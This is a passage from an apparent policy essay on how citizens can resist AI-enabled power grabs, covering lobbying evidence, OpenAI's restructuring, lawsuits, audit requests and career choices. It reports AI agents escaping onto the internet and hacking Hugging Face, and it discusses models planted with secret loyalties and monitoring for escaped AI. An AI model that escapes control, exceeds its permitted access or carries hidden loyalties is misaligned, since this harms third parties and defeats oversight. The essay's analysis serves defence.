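Reporters look for violations and seldom cover compliance, so these cases don't show how often police obey such limits. They do show that a limit should cover searches police ask someone else to run, and should give an outsider the power to check compliance. Detroit has a stronger arrangement. Police there wrongly arrested Robert Williams after a false facial recognition match, and he sued the city. Under the 2024 settlement, police may not arrest anyone based on facial recognition alone, and a federal court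 can enforce the terms for four years.

### Whether contacting a legislator changes votes

In *Call Your Legislator* (2014), Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole randomly chose which Michigan state legislators a campaign would target, because legislators who hear from many constituents about a bill may have supported it anyway. Constituents phoned the chosen legislators and asked them to support a particular bill. The calls raised the probability that a legislator supported the bill by about 12 percentage points, compared with legislators the campaign did not target. Bergan reports in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (2015) that the effect did not depend on party, gender or how competitive the district was. In Bergan's earlier experiment in New Hampshire, which used emails, the effect was 20 points.

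These are large effects for so little work, but both experiments took place in state legislatures, where legislators may hear from few people about most bills. Matthew Camp, Michael Schwam-Baird and Adam Zelizer later ran four lobbying experiments in two state legislatures and found no effect.

Changing a legislator's vote is also much easier than changing whether a bill passes. If a campaign targets 25 legislators and makes each 12 percentage points more likely to vote yes, it gains three votes on average, which matters only if the bill would otherwise have fallen just short. *Writing Your Representatives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a model to estimate that changing one outcome takes 17,000 messages in Michigan and 2.2 million in Congress. At five minutes a message, that is about 1,400 hours in Michigan and over 180,000 in Congress. The congressional figure is especially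 uncertain because it extrapolates from state legislatures to a much busier institution. Still, the estimates suggest that people with little time should start with their state legislature, or with a small congressional committee that is drafting the relevant text.

People who call a legislator should do so before the legislator has taken a public position. They should give their address, name the bill and ask for one specific thing. A group can also ask to meet the staff member who handles the subject.

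Lobbying succeeded in New York, where the governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, had supported the bill throughout that year's session, though nobody can tell how much difference the campaign made. Lobbying can also fail at the last step, as it did with California's SB 1047, which would have required developers to test their largest models for serious dangers and be able to shut them down. The legislature passed the bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it after heavy industry opposition. California's current law, SB 53, followed a year later with weaker requirements.

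### What donations and votes can do

Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested whether donations help people get meetings with members of Congress. In their experiment, described in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom were campaign donors. The organisation told a randomly chosen group of offices that the attendees were donors. Those offices made the member of Congress or chief of staff available 12.5% of the time, compared with 2.4% for offices that believed they would be meeting ordinary constituents.

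The gap is large, but the percentages rest on only about a dozen meetings, and the experiment measured access, not votes. In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, however, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent records requests to city governments in five states and found no evidence that donors got better treatment. The most likely explanation for the difference is that a records officer has a legal duty to answer and nothing to gain from a donor, while a member of Congress can choose whom to meet and needs money for the next campaign.

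Ordinary donors can't match the industry's spending. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that Leading the Future, the industry-backed group that opposes strict regulation, spent millions trying to influence at least 48 congressional races in 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given it $25 million. Small donations and volunteering go further in local races and primaries. *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience* reanalysed 240 American experiments on getting people to vote and found that letters, calls, texts and visits had effects 33% to 76% smaller in high-profile elections.

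Local votes on data centres in November 2026 were far more one-sided. Voters in ten states chose restrictions or rejected development in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δεσμεύεται για διαφάνεια στα νέα data centers της* (2026). Two days later, OpenAI promised to avoid non-disclosure agreements with officials, publish its water and energy use, and pay for the power its data centres need. The company said it had planned this for months, according to Bass's *OpenAI promises greater transparency in data centre deals after backlash* (2026). But local opposition had also been growing for months, and had disrupted at least 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter.

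Voters can therefore slow the construction of data centres, which few other groups outside the industry can do. But most of these votes were about electricity, water and noise, and they do little to prevent a power grab. A company that can't build in one county may build in another, and a shortage of sites could even protect the companies that already have the most computing power. A data-centre permit would address the danger more directly if it required the owner to disclose how much of the computing power it uses for its own AI research.

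### The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring

The most successful citizens' campaign over the control of an AI company relied on charity law. OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people, benefits all of humanity. In December 2024 it proposed ending the nonprofit's control of its business. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a charity is supposed to benefit, and California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in that state, so both could challenge the plan.

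In April 2025 a coalition of legal experts, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees asked them to do so in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025). Other groups, including the San Francisco Foundation, asked for the nonprofit's assets to be valued and governed independently. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. After negotiating further terms, the attorneys general agreed in October not to object to the restructuring. The table is based on the comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

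| | Before the restructuring | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit's control | It managed the company | None beyond a minority shareholder's | It appoints the company's directors and can dismiss them |
| What directors must put first | The charitable mission | Nothing; at best they would balance the mission against profit | Only the mission on safety and security; otherwise they may weigh profit |
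| The nonprofit's power over safety decisions | Yes | No | Yes, including halting a model's release |
| The nonprofit's right to govern AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Attorneys general's oversight | General powers over the charity | Almost none over the business | Powers over the charity and the agreed terms |

The attorneys general also gained ways to monitor OpenAI. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), senior company staff must be available to meet with state officials every quarter. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to give up its sole right to appoint directors, and must pay for experts to help the state review the change.

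It is hard to say how much of this the campaign achieved. Delaware began its review in October 2024, six months before the open letter. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits the two attorneys general with prompting the change of plan. Elon Musk was also suing to stop the restructuring. The letter probably gave the officials useful arguments and showed them that people outside the industry cared. It asked them to use power they already had, which is easier than persuading a legislature to create a new power.

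The new rules have changed the balance of power less than they appear to. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because it had never imposed its values on the business. Nearly the same people sit on the boards of the nonprofit and the company. Only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors serve solely on its board, and OpenAI appointed the second, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, about six weeks before the deadline, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. By September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) had found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff to help it oversee the company.

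There is also some evidence of real oversight from Musk's lawsuit, where the chair of the nonprofit's safety committee testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and that nobody had resisted. The largest gap for preventing a power grab is that a plotter inside the company could use a model without releasing it. The committee can also review safety practices during development, but OpenAI hasn't published the documents that define the limits of the committee's power to approve decisions.

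The attorneys general have continued to enforce the law. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued both the company and the nonprofit on 16 November. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state wants a judge to order safer practices and make OpenAI give up profits from risky ones. OpenAI replied that every major AI developer faces the same problem and that it has strengthened its safeguards. Because California relied on laws that apply to any business, the case is a better model for action against other AI companies than the restructuring campaign, which depended on OpenAI's history as a charity.

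### The lawsuit to halt frontier development

Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court on 12 November 2026. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. No judge had ordered a halt by early December. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* notes that the filing changed nothing for the companies' users.

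The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. They argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, and they cite recent hacking by AI agents and the chief executives' own warnings. A private group suing under this law must show that it lost money or property, and the plaintiffs say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. California's highest court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so this one has some chance of succeeding.

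Winning the order they want will be much harder. A judge would have to decide that developing frontier AI is itself unlawful, although California's legislature has so far regulated it mainly through disclosure. A Hawaii resident made an earlier, much smaller attempt in 2023, which he explained in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. He asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company could show that they were safe, but ChatGPT remained available there.

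Even a complete victory would only partly address power grabs. It could delay the automation of AI research at five companies, but it would not bind Chinese developers or the US government, and the companies would keep the models they had already built. A narrower order requiring outside oversight might do more, because an independent monitor with access to internal models could notice an executive misusing them. Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without such oversight, and the request was pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

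A lawsuit on this scale costs far more than most citizens can afford, but they can donate to the groups that bring one, or send evidence to an attorney general for free. A case can also be useful before it is decided, because each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. The testimony about OpenAI's safety committee became public this way.

### Which requests bear most directly on power grabs

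Most AI campaigns concern jobs, children's safety or accidents. A rule that helps with those problems may do nothing to stop an executive or president from misusing obedient AI. Davidson and colleagues recommend several measures against such misuse that citizens can turn into specific requests.

| Request | Who can grant it | What it would change | How to check whether it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
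| Independent audits that look for secret loyalties | Congress, state legislatures, government buyers | A rule, and how well outsiders can enforce it | A public report names the auditor, the model and the access the auditor had |
| Several independent suppliers for military AI | Congress, through the annual defence bill; the Pentagon | The balance of power between the army and any one company | Contracts show which underlying models each supplier uses |
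| Access to the strongest AI, and technical staff, for the legislature | Congress and the companies | The balance of power between the legislature and the executive | Congress's budget, staff lists and agreements with companies |
| A limit on how many armed AI systems one person can direct | Congress; the Pentagon | A rule, and the balance of power if engineers build the limit into the systems | Reports to the defence committees; tests that outsiders observe |

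Citizens should make their requests specific. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* mentions a proposal in Congress to require independent security audits of the most powerful models. A security audit might look only for ways that thieves could get in, so citizens should ask that it also cover hidden loyalties in the models and misuse by the company's own leaders. Those who ask the military to use several AI suppliers should also ask that every supplier's models be required to refuse unlawful orders.

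Access for legislators gets the least attention of these requests and may be the most valuable. In 1995 Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had given it independent technical advice. The NSA now examines unreleased models, while legislators depend largely on what companies and the executive branch choose to tell them. With its own experts and AI as strong as theirs, Congress could test what they tell it and look for loopholes in a proposed military system before funding it. The majority party could also use these tools against its opponents, so both parties' staff should have access, and independent staff should keep the logs.

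No campaign has yet shown that citizens can win these measures. 80,000 Hours says nobody knows what works against AI-enabled power concentration, because so few people have tried anything. Citizens will have an opportunity in January 2027, when the new Congress meets and its committees choose their priorities. A constituent could ask their representative, "Will you vote to require that the Pentagon's AI suppliers pass an independent audit for secret loyalties?" Voters could later check a yes against the representative's voting record, and a local reporter could ask about a refusal to answer.

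## How to choose a role and avoid doing harm

A voter can question a representative in five minutes, while an engineer could spend years making one company's models harder to tamper with. People choosing between such options can ask which warning signs they can see, what they can change, who would do the work if they didn't, what they might lose, and how soon it may be too late to act.

### Advice from people who work on the problem

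80,000 Hours ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, but advises most people to bear it in mind instead of working on it directly, because research is at an early stage and a badly executed plan could make things worse. It thinks direct work is probably the best option for anyone well placed to help. It advises people to choose something else if they lack good judgement on such a sensitive subject and have nobody with good judgement to advise them.

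Keeping the risk in mind can still change how people do their jobs. For example, a security manager who restricts access to a new model can check whether the restriction also covers the chief executive.

On The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Davidson suggested several places where people could work directly on preventing power grabs. Engineers at AI companies can protect models from tampering, and other staff can help draft the terms on which companies sell AI to governments. Outside organisations could learn to test models for secret loyalties. People with military connections could help armed forces agree on purchasing rules, such as requiring AI systems to follow the law and dividing control over them.

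Davidson thinks a company should avoid seeming to constrain an elected government. It could explain that it can't guarantee a powerful model's safety without monitoring what the model does. That monitoring would also catch a person giving illegal instructions. The explanation is true, but the company should also say that the monitoring is meant to catch illegal instructions, because officials who discovered this later might feel misled.

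Specialists disagree about who poses the main danger. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, says in *New 80k problem profile* that the profile isn't a consensus view, and that some people mostly worry about company heads and others about heads of state. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, she leaned towards measures that would help in either case, such as AI fact-checking tools for the public and access to the best AI for legislators, judges and investigative journalists. Her priorities offer more ways to help than Davidson's for people who have never worked in an AI company or an army.

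### How many people and how much money

80,000 Hours knows of a few dozen people working on this risk, only some of them full-time. The research group EuroSafeAI estimates in a LessWrong post that perhaps a dozen people work on it full-time. Both counts are informal and leave out the many judges, election officials and reporters who protect democracy without thinking about AI. Carnegie Endowment's *AI and Democracy* (2026) describes even the wider field of AI and democracy as "diverse, fragmented, and boutique".

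The known funding is also small. Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* describes a programme of up to $4 million for 13 projects, an average of at most about $300,000 each. The projects include investigative journalism, a tracker of AI companies' lobbying and an index of how AI helps concentrate power. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* may lead to a larger effort. In 2026 it offered typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year, as well as about three months of support for individuals to move into the field. The request gives no total, but Longview directed over $50 million to all its causes in 2025, according to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*.

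AI safety as a whole has much more money. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that one nonprofit, Redwood Research, runs on a $36 million grant, nine times the size of the Future of Life Institute's whole programme. The next wave of such funding depends on two AI companies going public. The people who watch these companies could then depend on wealth the companies created, so auditors should at least disclose their funders.

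Longview stopped taking applications in July 2026. Forethought's *Expression of interest (power concentration)*, which offered funding, expert advice and introductions, closed in February. Anyone who wants to switch careers now should find a job or a new funding round before resigning.

### Three people and their options

The three people in the table are invented.

| | Machine-learning engineer at a frontier AI company | Procurement officer at a defence ministry | Teacher with five hours a month |
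|---|---|---|---|
| Signs they can see | Who can alter a model's training, and who is exempt from logging | Draft contracts, waivers, and who may change a system's instructions | Public contracts, votes, court files and news |
| What they can change | Controls on training and access | Contract terms and acceptance tests | A local rule, a legislator's priorities or a newsroom's budget |
| How replaceable they are | Easy to replace as an engineer, but perhaps not as someone who would object | A successor might simply use the standard contract | Very replaceable in a national campaign, much less so where nobody else is checking |
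| What they risk | Their job, their shares and a lawsuit | Their career, and prosecution if they reveal secrets | Mostly their time |
| When the chance may close | When AI takes over the work, perhaps within a few years | When the ministry signs the contract | When the council or legislature votes |

The engineer's willingness to object may matter more than her technical skill. Suppose there is a 30% chance that she would report a hidden exemption from logging, and a 5% chance that her replacement would. By staying, she raises the chance that someone in her position reports it by 25 percentage points. But her work also helps the company advance, and her salary and friendships may gradually make her less willing to object. If she sees nothing important in her current job, she could move to a team that protects the training process.

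On AXRP, Davidson pointed out that much of AI security focuses on stopping thieves from copying a model's weights, whereas a plotter would need to change them. The engineer could ask her security team to rank its projects by how well each would prevent unauthorised changes. She should not secretly train the model to resist coups. Davidson wants this to be taboo because it is so similar to planting a secret loyalty, and colleagues could not tell her good motive from a bad one.

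The procurement officer has less technical knowledge but can make a requirement binding. Longview suggests working towards treating chat logs and records of AI agents' actions as official records that agencies must keep. If the officer put this in a contract, a court could later reconstruct who gave an improper order. He should also watch for what *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* (Bernard, 2026) calls "symbolic safeguards", meaning oversight without real enforcement. He could ask who has the power to stop the purchase and when anyone last used that power.

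Davidson warns that clumsy work on military procurement could "poison the well". If the officer began by talking about a presidential coup, his colleagues might stop listening. The officer could instead ask how the system would handle a forged or unlawful order, which his colleagues already have reason to care about.

The teacher has 60 hours a year, and a single public records investigation could take 40 of them, so one local project is more realistic than trying to follow national AI policy. She could instead spend those hours tutoring for $40 an hour and donate the $2,400, enough to pay a reporter on $60,000 a year for about two weeks. The donation would probably achieve more than 60 hours of her own research, unless she knows the town well or nobody else is looking into it.

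### Ways that action can backfire

Describing how a power grab might work could give ambitious people ideas, but the basic concept is already public, and defenders can't prepare for a danger they don't understand. A detailed method is more dangerous than a general warning, so researchers who find a new way to hide a loyalty in an AI model could publish how often auditors detected it and share the method only with people who can fix the weakness. 80,000 Hours favours work that is hard to misuse, such as audits and transparency. Some of this work still needs care. Longview warns that tools for checking how companies train models could also let a government control the training.

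Warnings might also start a race to seize power, because a company head who believes that a rival or the president is about to do so may decide to act first. People have less reason to fear a power grab when they can see that nobody is attempting one, so the best response is evidence that rivals can check. For instance, two companies could agree to let the same auditor inspect both on the same terms. Telling one side to get ahead of the other would increase the danger.

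A measure can also reduce one group's power by giving it to another. Suppose the risk of a power grab is 4% from a company and 4% from the government. A law that puts the company under the president's direct control might cut the company risk to 1% but raise the government risk to 8%, increasing the total from about 8% to about 9%. Weakening government oversight could instead lower the government risk and raise the company risk. Hadshar worries that measures aimed at one kind of power grab may only shift the risk. Campaigners can still oppose a dangerous company, but they should ask who would gain the power it lost. It is safer to divide oversight among a regulator, the legislature and independent auditors, with courts able to review their decisions.

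False accusations are likely because even a good warning sign usually has an innocent explanation. They can ruin someone's career and make the next warning less credible. A leader can also accuse opponents of plotting as an excuse to remove them. Staying silent is risky too, so people should report what they saw without speculating about motives, and give the person a chance to answer.

Softer language can make cooperation easier. Davidson, for example, prefers to talk about "system integrity" rather than preventing secret loyalties. An AI system has integrity if it does what its maker says it does and nobody has tampered with it. A company can present work on this as part of making a product that even people who distrust its staff can trust. But the softer language shouldn't hide the purpose from someone who asks.

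If one political party adopts the issue, the other may come to oppose it. In *Democrats Have Been Quietly War-Gaming AI for ‘Tactical’ Protests*, Winters presents a Harvard workshop on AI and democracy movements as Democrats' preparation for protests modelled on military systems. Longview warns that work on power concentration could become politicised and refuses to fund partisan proposals.

Complete neutrality isn't possible, because whoever holds office belongs to some party. Much of the recent American evidence concerns a Republican administration, and omitting it to seem balanced would be misleading. Campaigners can apply the same standard to both parties, look for sponsors in each, and ask whether they would accept a proposed power in the hands of the politician they trust least.

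### The trade-off with other dangers from AI

Some people want fewer companies to develop frontier AI because they worry about dangers other than power grabs. If there were only one developer, fewer people could misuse its models to make biological weapons. Like a single national project, a sole developer would also be under less pressure to rush its safety tests, but its leaders would have exclusive access to the technology. 80,000 Hours finds it unclear whether concentrating power would reduce these other risks overall, partly because competing to become the sole developer could encourage reckless decisions.

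On AXRP, Davidson said that preventing coups and preventing an AI takeover conflict mainly over how many AI projects there should be. He thought a carefully designed central project could make a coup less likely than under the existing system, which barely constrained the companies, but that several well-regulated projects would be safer still. Hadshar favours a model based on Intelsat, the international organisation created in the 1960s to run communications satellites. Under this model, an international body would hire several competing AI developers.

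Davidson argues that even two separate developers would provide much of the protection. Each could search the other's models for secret loyalties, and an army could have one company's model control a robot and let the other's shut it down. If each company independently had a 5% chance of producing a compromised model, the chance that both models were compromised would be 0.25%. A third company would lower the chance that all were compromised to about 0.01%, a much smaller gain, and would add another competitor to the race. But companies share staff, data and suppliers, so the real benefit of each extra developer would be smaller.

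Open-weight models spread power more widely, but users can remove their safeguards. A Future of Life Institute grant supports a call for research on safeguards that are harder to remove. Until such safeguards work well, giving the most dangerous capabilities to several trusted institutions, such as legislatures and auditors, may be a better compromise than secrecy or full release.

Many other measures reduce both dangers. Audits can find hidden objectives, whether planted or accidental, and whistleblower protection helps staff report either problem. Monitoring how a company's computing power is used also helps. It needs to detect unauthorised use, since an AI system that had escaped control might run secretly, but it also has to cover authorised use, because an executive plotting to seize power would probably have permission to use the computers.

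### Deciding in advance when to act

Davidson encourages AI company staff to decide beforehand what would make them blow the whistle. Otherwise, they may get used to each reasonable-looking step in turn, especially if they would lose money or friends by objecting. He also suggests that staff look for positive evidence that nobody could give an AI system a secret loyalty. Staff could then also treat the company's failure to provide that evidence by a certain date as a reason to act.

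The level of certainty someone needs depends on the action. Compared with doing nothing, an action is worthwhile when:

chance that the suspicion is right > harm if wrong ÷ (harm if wrong + benefit if right)

Suppose a discreet question would do 99 times as much good if the suspicion is right as harm if it is wrong. The question is then worth asking whenever the chance that the suspicion is right is above 1%. A public accusation that would do only four times as much good as harm needs a chance above 20%. A warning sign that leaves a 7.5% chance of a power grab would therefore justify the question but not the accusation. These values are guesses, and an accusation that passes the test may still be worse than a confidential report, but the calculation shows why people should start with actions that do little harm if they are wrong.

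| Person | Sign chosen in advance | First action | If there is no good answer by a set date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | A senior executive can use the strongest model without logging | Ask the security team for the reason and an end date | See an independent lawyer about reporting it to an independent director or a regulator |
| Procurement officer | One official could change an armed system's instructions alone | Request a second approver in writing | Decline to approve the contract, record the reason and tell an inspector general |
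| Teacher | The council plans to drop a limit on police AI without a public hearing | Ask her councillor why | Take the documents to a reporter and speak at the next meeting |

Companies can make similar commitments. Longview wants work on red lines for what AI companies supply to governments, with "publicly visible triggers". If a company promised to stop supplying a model to a government that removed a particular safeguard, outsiders could check whether the company kept its promise.

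A fixed list will miss signs that nobody expected, and a plotter who knows the list can try to stay just below each threshold. People should therefore review their lists regularly, perhaps every six months. To avoid weakening a threshold just as events approach it, they can give a copy to someone they trust and explain every change to that person before making it.
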